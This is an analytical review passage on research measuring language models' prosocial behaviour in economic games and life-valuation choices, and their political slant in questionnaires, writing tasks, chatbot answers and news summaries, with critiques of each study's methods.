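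In Dillion and colleagues' study, the most useful comparison for understanding the shifted average is between two prompts for Llama. When asked to estimate each country's average answer to the family questions, Llama gave figures that averaged 2.83, close to the human average of 2.86. When it answered as 16,000 individual respondents, described by traits such as age, education and religion, the average fell to 2.64. The direct estimates were more accurate, which suggests that role-playing individuals introduces an error that a lack of information about public opinion doesn't explain.

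It is unclear whether this error is progressive. The survey mixes liberal and traditional statements, so a lower average could come from response bias instead of a leaning. An average close to the human one can also hide errors that cancel out. On single questions, Llama's estimates for a country were typically off by about 0.6 points.

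## Sharing money, cooperating and choosing between lives

Economic games test prosocial behavior more directly than self-descriptions or simulated surveys. They set a player's gain against someone else's, and economists have run them with people for decades, so the models' results can be compared with human ones.

### Three games with $100

In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of 616 experiments found that people with $100 to divide give about $28 on average, though few give exactly that. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) cites the review's finding that 36 per cent of people gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

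*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reviews experiments on the ultimatum game, where the stranger can refuse the offer. In these experiments, people offer about $40 on average and often refuse less than $20. The difference between the $28 and the $40 suggests that part of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid refusal.

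In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each has $100 and can either keep it (defect) or send it to the other (cooperate), who receives double. If both send, each ends up with $200. If both keep, each has $100. If only one sends, the sender has nothing and the other has $300. Each player gets more by keeping, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both send than if both keep. In experiments where people play once, they cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

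None of this money is real to a model, so giving away $50 costs it no more than giving away $5.

### Cooperation among 25 models

The largest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games in about 52,000 trials. Ten of the games set private gain against the common good, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt explained the payoffs, gave the total number of rounds (usually ten) and listed every earlier move. It labelled the options with random letters, so the word "cooperate" couldn't nudge a model towards cooperating.

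The models behaved alike in games that reward coordination or thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ran from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Fourteen of the 25 cooperated more often than the human 37 per cent and eleven less often, although the comparison is loose because those people played only once. The table shows nine of the models, with their cooperation rates overall and after each kind of move by the opponent:

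| Model | Overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

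Most of the cooperative models cooperated more often with opponents that had just cooperated, but Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with opponents that had just defected.

Affonso reports that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Anthropic's four larger models are consistent with this, as they all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's six from 8.3 to 56.8. In the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between models. Randomly reassigning the 25 models among the seven developers would give 25 per cent on average, so the developer may be a poor predictor even if it is the best single one.

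Cooperation also changed between model generations, rising at Google and falling at OpenAI. In Google's Gemini Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent (version 2.0) to 28.5 (2.5) and 56.8 (3). In OpenAI's mini models, it fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o mini) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1 mini) and 6.3 (GPT-5 mini). Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI, a fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, compares GPT-4o mini with the smaller GPT-5 nano, so the two models differ in size as well as generation.

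Neither trend is clear in the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 per cent.

### Opponents and the last round

The design complicates comparisons between large and small models. Sixteen mostly small models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once in each combination, so their opponents cooperated more often. Opponents cooperated with Claude Opus 4.6 in 72 per cent of the rounds that Affonso used to measure its responses, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50 per cent.

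Based on the rates in the table, if Haiku had faced the same mix of opponents' moves as Opus and responded to each kind of move as it did, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of those rounds instead of 37, compared with 68 for Opus. Nearly half of the gap between the two models therefore comes from differences in their opponents' moves. This estimate is rough because some opponents cooperated in response to the model's own moves.

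Cooperation in a long game may be self-interested, since a player who defects early can expect retaliation. The last round is more revealing because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, which was the last, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of last rounds, though Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32 per cent.

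The Gemini pattern looks like reputation-building, whereas the three Claude models cooperated even in the last round, when it could no longer benefit them. This is the study's best evidence of a prosocial leaning, but Affonso notes that these models may not have accounted for the last round being different. If so, their final move just continued a pattern of copying a cooperative opponent.

Cooperation is also only one part of prosocial behaviour, and a model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Llama 3.3 70B was among the least cooperative models but scored 0.59 on Affonso's index of trust, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models (0.57).

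### Giving to a stranger who cannot refuse

The evidence that models are generous is strongest in the dictator game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models to divide an amount, usually $10, between themselves and a participant, using ten neutral versions of the instruction and running each one ten times. Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people give 28 per cent. When the models didn't split it evenly, they tended to give more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, while Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined to keep it.

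The prompt's wording may have encouraged even splits. An instruction to decide how to "distribute" money between two parties implies that both should get some, and a model with no use for money has little reason to depart from half. Small changes to the unit also affected the split. Gemini gave away much more when the currency was written as "BTC" than when it was written as "Bitcoin".

Polachek and colleagues obtained less uniform results with instructions from a 2011 experiment in Northeast India. The economists who ran that experiment had worded the instructions to draw low offers so that they could study refusals. Polachek and colleagues gave these instructions to ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Each model made 150 decisions under each condition, in both the ultimatum game and a dictator version.

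The human data cover only the ultimatum game. Four models consistently offered more than the Indian participants, two (DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) consistently offered less, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The paper is inconsistent about some of the other models, and describes Kimi K1.5's offers as higher than people's in one place and lower in another.

In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing. The DeepSeek chat model that Einwiller and colleagues tested had split the money evenly in nearly every condition. The models reason differently and the studies posed the question differently, so the contrast can't be attributed to either difference alone, but it shows that not all DeepSeek models split the money evenly.

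People offer a stranger more in the ultimatum game, where the stranger can refuse the offer, than in the dictator game, where the stranger can't. Only five of the ten models did the same, and the other five gave more in the dictator game. That second pattern is hard to explain as strategy or as a steady concern for the stranger, who is no needier in one game than in the other.

### Generous offers and the reasons behind them

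Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game with pots of $10 to $10,000. Each model made offers and also gave the lowest share it would accept. In some prompts it played for itself and in others it advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. The table shows averages over all these cases, as percentages of the pot:

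| Model | Offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |

Araujo and Uhlig use the term "altruistic mode" for offers of well over half the money. People seldom make such offers, though most of the six models did in at least some conditions. But the models also had to explain their offers, and the explanations mostly concern the risk of refusal. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, on the grounds that this would make acceptance more likely. An offer of $5 would have been almost as safe, so the advice reflects poor strategy more than kindness. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but these reasons give little support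 for calling the offers altruistic.

An average can hide large differences between conditions, as it would for Llama 3.3 70B. The model offered nearly the whole pot when it played for itself against another AI, but when it advised a person, its offers fell by about 72 percentage points, to roughly 20 per cent of a $10 pot. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also offered less when advising a person, while the other two models hardly changed.

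This would make sense if a model gives freely because it has nothing to lose, and becomes careful once a user's money is at stake. But the advice prompts also began by asking for help with "an economic problem", and the others did not, so some models may have given the textbook answer because the prompt mentioned economics.

### System prompts, personas and moods

Some companies' standing instructions make models more generous. Einwiller and colleagues gave their eight models the published system prompts of several chatbots. DeepSeek's prompt clearly raised giving in DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama, and Grok's prompt raised it in all of these except DeepSeek. Claude's prompt and one-line prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to any model. The companies may not have intended these effects, since they write system prompts for chatbots that answer questions,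 not for dividing money.

Personas also change how much models give, but a researcher could not predict these changes from human studies. Ma gave GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 personas with random combinations of age, sex, income, occupation and personality type. Their gifts still clustered at nothing and at half. Personas with higher household incomes gave more in the Gemma and Llama models and less in Phi-3 and Qwen. Llama 3.1 405B reproduced ten of 14 influences on human giving, and GPT-4o reproduced two.

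The models responded more alike to changes in the situation than to changes in the persona. Like people, most gave more to a friend than to a stranger, and more to a stranger they would meet afterwards than to one they would not. Most also gave less, as people do, when the rules allowed them to take money from the other player.

Other details in the prompt also had an effect. Nine of Polachek and colleagues' ten models offered less when the prompt mentioned that they already had 493 rupees, which had made no significant difference to the Indian participants. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness made reasoning models give more in a dictator game, as it does with people. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that telling GPT-4 more about its opponent changed how it played.

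### Willingness to help

Giving money is only a small part of prosocial behavior. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProSim, a simulation with six everyday situations: helping, donating, volunteering, cooperating, recycling and sharing. Five models played 104 invented people, each with demographic details and psychological traits such as empathy, and rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to act. The researchers also presented the same situations to 54 real people.

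Only GPT-3.5 expressed more willingness than the human participants did on average. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B came next, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B. Saying one is willing takes no sacrifice and sounds good, so a bias toward answers that make a good impression should have pushed all five models above the human average. The models may have scored lower because the researchers drew their assigned traits from human distributions. With so few human participants, the order of the closest scores is uncertain.

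Monetary incentives were highly effective in raising people's willingness, but they worked reliably on only two of the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Rules and penalties had a more consistent effect across models.

### What models expect of people

A model may also be generous because it has learned to overestimate how generous people are. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. For each experiment, they asked how 1,000 people in that country would choose. In the 94 experiments with standard rules, people gave 30.6 per cent of the money on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4 per cent. Its prediction was too high in 74 of the 94.

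GPT-4 correctly predicted that people tend to give nothing, half or everything, but got the proportions wrong. In the 41 experiments with detailed data, it predicted that 21.6 per cent of people would give everything, when 8.5 per cent did, and that 22.3 per cent would give nothing, when 34.7 per cent did. The error was larger when players could also take money from the other person. People took 16.7 per cent on average, while GPT-4 predicted that they would give 17.6 per cent.

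The published version of the study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (2025), found the same optimism in GPT-4o. A model with this belief would give too much if it tried to act like a normal person. Polachek and colleagues' results are consistent with that, because telling models to imitate a human raised the ultimatum offers of seven of their ten models, most of which already offered more than people did. Capraro and colleagues' two optimistic models are both old and from the same company, so the finding may not extend to current models.

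### Putting an exchange rate on lives

Researchers have also made models choose whom to save. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, presenting every pair in both orders. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more consistently the model prefers that outcome to others.

Their method treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

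Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. To compare groups of people, the researchers estimated the utility of saving *N* members of each group as *a* + *b* ln *N*, and worked out how many people in one group had the same utility as one person in another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones.

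Such exchange rates sound more extreme than the choices behind them. Suppose that a model chooses to save one person from group X over one from group Y 76 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a utility gap of 0.7 if the square root in the formula equals 1. If *b* is the same for both groups, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power 0.7/*b*, so it depends heavily on how much the model cares about numbers:

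| Weight on numbers (*b*) | Lives in Y equal to one life in X |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 33 |

The preference between the groups is the same in all three rows. A rate of 33 to 1 can therefore come from a model that mildly favours one group and whose choices barely depend on how many people are at stake. That is a worrying fault, but a different one from valuing 33 people in one group no more than one person in the other.

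The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied the method to newer models from several companies in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025), and compared lives by race, sex and immigration status as well as by country. Most of the models valued white people's lives less than those of people of other races, and men's lives less than women's. Grok 4 Fast was the main exception, valuing the groups roughly equally.

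A model that cared equally about everyone would save the larger number, so this pattern isn't prosocial. It is closer to a progressive leaning, or an exaggeration of one, because the models favoured groups that the left tends to see as disadvantaged. It is also hard to reconcile with Martorell and colleagues' finding that models' treatment of users' requests about gaining power differed only slightly by nationality. A forced choice doesn't let a model call the lives equal, so even a weak association can decide the answer.

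### Labels and the words "yes" and "no"

Trivial changes to a dilemma can reverse a model's choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They reproduced its results for Llama 2 7B, which appeared to favour sparing the old, the fit and men. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of these preferences reversed.

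The cause was Llama 2's tendency to choose by label, combined with an imbalance in the scenarios. The model favoured "Case 1" under the old labels and nearly always chose "(B)" under the new ones. Where the scenarios set pets against humans, Case 1 spared the pets in 6,278 scenarios and Case 2 did so in only 2,039. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have spared the pets three-quarters of the time, even with no preference for pets.

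Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios so that each kind of option came first equally often. Some smaller models' preferences then largely disappeared, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed several. To see how stable the individual choices were, the researchers counted how many answers changed when they altered the form of the question but not its content. A model that answered at random between two options would change half of them:

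| Model | New labels, "(A)" and "(B)" | "Case 1" and "Case 2" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 36.7% |

Even the largest of these models therefore changed more than a third of its life-and-death decisions because two labels had traded places.

The utility method has better protection against this, since Mazeika and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would look indifferent instead of biased. They also varied the labels, and GPT-4o still ranked outcomes in much the same order. But a stable ranking of many different outcomes doesn't guarantee a stable choice between two nearly equal ones, such as lives that differ only by nationality or race. The models Oh and Demberg tested are also several generations old, and none of their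 dilemmas concerned race or nationality.

Yes-or-no questions can also mislead, because models may favour one answer however the question is framed. Affonso cites a 2025 study by Cheung and others, which found that post-training gives models a bias between "yes" and "no" in moral dilemmas, along with a preference for inaction of 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. Braun's tests with legal questions showed a similar bias towards "no". A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to move a scarce medicine from one hospital to another and when asked whether to leave it where it is. Anyone who asked only one of these questions could mistake the bias for a preference between the two groups of patients.

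### Why conduct varies more than opinion

Prosocial behavior is much less consistent across models than progressive opinion. In the recent political audits, nearly every model was on the same side of the midpoint, and the models differed mainly in how far from it they were. In the games, models fall on both sides of the human average, and a company's models can switch sides from one version to the next. More progressive models also aren't consistently more prosocial. GPT-5 was the closest of six models to Democrats in Törnberg and Schimmel's default test of the 30 most partisan questions, while its smaller relatives GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were the least cooperative of the 25 models Affonso tested.

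One likely reason is that a game has a textbook solution. Economics courses teach that a rational player defects in the prisoner's dilemma and offers almost nothing in the ultimatum game, and a model's training data presumably repeats this many times. The model can therefore treat the prompt as a question about fairness or as an exercise with a correct answer. GPT-5 mini justified an offer of 1 per cent by reasoning that a rational opponent would accept anything above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 worked out how little it could offer without being refused. A question about abortion or immigration has no such solution to calculate.

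The games also don't specify whose interests the model should serve. An assistant is meant to help a user, but in a game it may have no user, or it may be playing with the user's money. Giving everything away and bargaining hard can both seem helpful, depending on whom the model treats as its client. This may be why Llama 3.3's offers changed so drastically when it advised a person instead of playing for itself. A low offer therefore doesn't prove that a model is selfish, since it may be bargaining on a user's behalf.

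Strategy can't be the whole explanation, because the models also differed in how willing they were to help in the ProSim situations, which involved no opponent. ProSim measured an attitude, much as the political questionnaires did, and four of the five models scored lower than people. Models from different companies do share a narrower prosocial leaning, in that they rate care for others highly and usually split the money evenly in simple dictator games.

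## What models write and what chatbots tell users

People usually ask chatbots to draft a letter, explain a proposal or summarise the news, rather than to rate their agreement with a statement, as questionnaires do. The progressive leaning also appears in these texts, at least in American tests, but it is weaker than the questionnaires suggest and varies with the task, the issue and the country. The studies of ordinary output cover only political opinion, not prosocial conduct.

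Free text is closer to everyday use than multiple choice, but it is much harder to score. An essay on immigration can lean left or right through the arguments it includes, their order and what it leaves out. Researchers have to turn all of this into a number, and with thousands of texts they usually use another language model to do it.

These judges also make mistakes. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models label news articles by political leaning, the models often called neutral articles left-leaning. They recognised 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) gave four models a similar task and found that the errors depended on the topic. All four tended to place articles about elections too far to the right, and three tended to place articles about race too far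 to the left.

### Six models before a Swedish election

The largest recent writing test is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, by Bastiaan Bruinsma of Chalmers University of Technology and colleagues. In the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election, they collected Swedish texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's current chat model.

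The texts covered 107 proposals, such as a wealth tax or leaving NATO. The researchers took 97 of them from three Swedish voting advice applications, which also list the positions of the eight parties in parliament, and added ten of their own. The 77 writing tasks came from IssueBench, a collection of templates based on real users' requests, and ranged from policy briefs and speeches to Instagram captions. Each combination of proposal and task had three versions, one neutral, one asking why the proposal is a good idea and one asking why it is a bad idea. Each model therefore received 24,717 prompts, for a total of 148,302.

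Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted each text into one of six categories: only for the proposal (scored 2), mostly for (1), balanced (0), mostly against (−1), only against (−2), or refusal (not scored). The researchers had prepared 540 texts for human coders to check, but the coders had not finished. For each proposal, the researchers averaged a model's scores on the neutral prompts and measured how far that average was from each party's position, which was −2, −1, 1 or 2.

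The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52. The Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, were almost as close to Grok. But the gaps between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often land near the centre of Swedish politics.

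I put less weight on the middle position than the press release does, because the distance measure favours it. If two left-wing parties support a wealth tax, one mildly (1) and one firmly (2), a model that writes a balanced text scores 0 and is twice as far from the firm party as from the mild one. If the model tilts left and scores 0.5, it is three times as far from the firm party as from the mild one. Parties with firm views will always look distant from a model that includes counterarguments. A model that balanced every text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and all 48 distances in the study fall in that range.

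The wording of the prompts also pushes models towards the middle. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites one side of the argument. In the neutral condition, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals.

On average, the models other than Grok wrote in favour of introducing a third legal gender, but also in favour of repealing Sweden's existing Gender Recognition Act. They also wrote more for than against sending children to prison. The models tend to argue for whatever the prompt proposes, so their support for left-wing and right-wing proposals partly cancels out, much as it does when someone answering a questionnaire tends to agree with its statements.

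### How Grok differed

Comparisons between the models are safer, because they all received the same prompts. Each model's scores across the 107 proposals correlated with the other models' scores at an average of between 0.77 and 0.82, except for Grok's, which averaged 0.63. The largest differences were on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
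| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Deport foreign nationals immediately, even for minor offences | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |

Grok was also the model most inclined to write only in favour of a proposal, which it did in most of its texts on 50 of the 107 proposals. That habit would raise its scores on any proposal, including the first five in the table, which are all conservative. But it can't explain why Grok wrote more against a third legal gender than for it.

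All six models usually took the side the user asked for, whatever their default. They argued for a proposal 83 to 93 per cent of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it 97 to 99 per cent of the time when the prompt called it a bad one.

### The Washington Post's test

A mid-2026 test by *The Washington Post* produced a very different headline in The Decoder, *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The article reports that the newspaper asked six chatbots political questions and noted whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both.

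GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It argued for higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which one public insurer covers everyone. Like DeepSeek, it argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and was the only chatbot to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory.

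The owners of two of the chatbots promote them as alternatives to liberal AI. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, including on transgender rights, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Half of the answers from Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab, contained only left-leaning arguments, although Gab advertises its "Christian values and conservative principles".

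These percentages are less precise than they look. All of them are consistent with a test of 30 answers per chatbot, in which case the gap between Claude (43 per cent) and Grok (40 per cent) would be a single answer. They may also be unstable. In the LessWrong rerun described earlier, 34 per cent of GPT-5.5's replies to the full set of questions contained only left-wing arguments.

### Why the two tests disagree

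Five developers' models appear in both tests, though only DeepSeek and Grok did so in the same version. The table sets the *Post*'s measure of one-sidedness beside the number of Swedish proposals on which most of a model's texts were balanced:

| Developer's model | US answers with only left-leaning arguments | Swedish proposals with mostly balanced texts (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 77 |
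| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 |
| Claude | 43% | 31 |
| Grok | 40% | 9 |
| Gemini | 7% | 43 |

The two tests agree fairly well except on GPT, which was the most one-sided chatbot in the American test but by far the most balanced in the Swedish one. In both tests, Gemini was the most balanced of the other four, DeepSeek was often one-sided, and Grok was the furthest right.

Differences in scoring can't explain why GPT looked less balanced in the *Post*'s test. Under the *Post*'s scoring, an answer with one opposing argument should have counted as presenting both sides, while the Swedish researchers would have put it in the "mostly for" or "mostly against" category. The *Post*'s standard should therefore have made GPT look more balanced. The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation, since a direct question invites a position and a policy brief invites pros and cons. OpenAI's two models may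 also have behaved differently.

For the other models, the choice of reference point probably matters more. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study that used the same kind of writing tasks on American issues found every model nearer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Writing tasks therefore don't remove the leaning. But in a two-party system, any position slightly left of the middle is nearer to the left-wing party. Sweden has eight parties, and the one nearest to the models is left of centre on the economy and has moved right on crime and defence. Sweden also has higher taxes and more public welfare, so a text that defends public health care can be left-wing in the United States but unremarkable in Sweden.

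Separating these explanations would require giving the same model versions the same tasks in both countries and scoring the texts the same way.

### What readers on both sides think

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans, rather than a model, rate answers on 20 issues that divide the country, such as abortion and gun control. The researchers took 200 questions, some neutral and some angry, from Reddit posts and gave them to five models with minimal instructions. They also had GPT-5.4 answer from the liberal side, from the conservative side, and with one paragraph for each side.

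Participants first gave their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
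| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The deliberately one-sided answers provide a scale for judging the others, which most measures of political leaning lack. A text written to be liberal produced a gap of 0.28 between liberals' and conservatives' approval. The gap was 0.12 for GPT-5.4's default answers, a little over two-fifths as large, and 0.06 for Claude's, about a fifth. These fractions are rough, because approval may not change in proportion to slant, but they suggest that the default answers do lean liberal, though much less than advocacy would. Conservatives' general distrust of AI can't explain the gaps, because both groups approved almost equally of answers that presented both sides.

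The averages also hide differences between issues. On school vouchers, and on whether the US constitution should protect hate speech, most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives than with liberals. Grok's gap is near zero partly because its leanings on different issues cancel out. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

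In *Measuring Perceived Slant*, an earlier and larger study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them directly about slant. The raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed, although they had less reason to object. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that raters saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model's answers on 18 of the 30 questions.

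Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that raters found Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, the same two extremes as in the *Post*'s test. GPT also had the largest gap in Stray and colleagues' study. The balanced Swedish texts are therefore the exception for OpenAI.

A short instruction to be neutral made the answers more ambivalent, reduced the slant that raters perceived, and made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models. In contrast, some models' leanings persisted when Debevc and colleagues told them to answer the PCT as centrists. A leaning that a short instruction can reduce is easier to correct, though most users won't think to add the instruction.

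### Summaries of the news

A model has less room to show its own leanings when it summarizes a text, because someone else supplied the content. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets, using the AI features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. They then had a language model rate the articles and summaries for slant.

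The summaries were more neutral overall than the articles. The browsers toned down the slant of 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones, and 95 per cent of neutral articles stayed neutral. Much of the difference between left and right came from Edge, which toned down 53 per cent of right-leaning articles and 34 per cent of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

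Attitudes to the Republican Party were a clearer exception. On average, the browsers neutralised 41 per cent of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23 per cent of those that were hostile to them. The sample had about five hostile articles for every favourable one. In the summaries, the ratio rises to about 6.6 to 1, ignoring the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side. So a browser can make individual articles more neutral while making the overall coverage of one party more lopsided. Xia and colleagues caution that this may reflect how the articles express praise and criticism, not a bias in the browsers. For instance, summaries would have this effect if they dropped a columnist's compliments but kept a report of a politician's trial.

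In one study, most models' summaries seemed to lean right. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models sets of articles to summarise. Each set covered one event, with equal numbers of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers, so a balanced summary would have been a third left-leaning, a third centrist and a third right-leaning. The right-leaning share was above a third for all 13 models and larger than the left-leaning share for ten of them. It was largest for Gemma 3 27B, at 66 per cent, compared with a left-leaning share of 25 per cent. The centrist share never exceeded 22 per cent for any model.

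Huang and colleagues measured leaning with a classifier, a small language model that other researchers had trained to label news text as left, centre or right. A summary counts as right-leaning if it resembles the text the classifier was trained to label as right, whether or not it supports any right-wing policy, so a summary that quotes a Republican senator at length might qualify.

The expected third is also right only if the classifier isn't biased towards any answer. All 13 models, from three companies, seemed to avoid the centre, so I suspect that the classifier seldom recognises a centrist summary. Running it on summaries that people had judged balanced would test this. Until then, the result is weak evidence that these models favour the right. It also doesn't contradict the questionnaires, since a model can give left-wing answers about policy and still select a conservative outlet's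 facts.

Zhang and colleagues measured resemblance differently and found almost no leaning. They had Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT summarise centrist reports on 1,018 political events. They then compared each summary with articles on the same event from left-wing and right-wing outlets, using software that converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The summaries were mostly about equally close to both sides. Gemini's were nearer to the right than GPT's, but by only 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

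### The developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, on models they have since replaced. Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts, one from a left-wing and one from a right-wing point of view, and checks whether the model engages equally with both, acknowledges opposing views, and refuses either request (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Anthropic reported that its most capable models remained highly even-handed. According to eWeek, Claude models refused 3 to 5 per cent of requests, compared with almost none for Grok 4 and 9 per cent for Llama 4.

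Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but had not done what the user asked.

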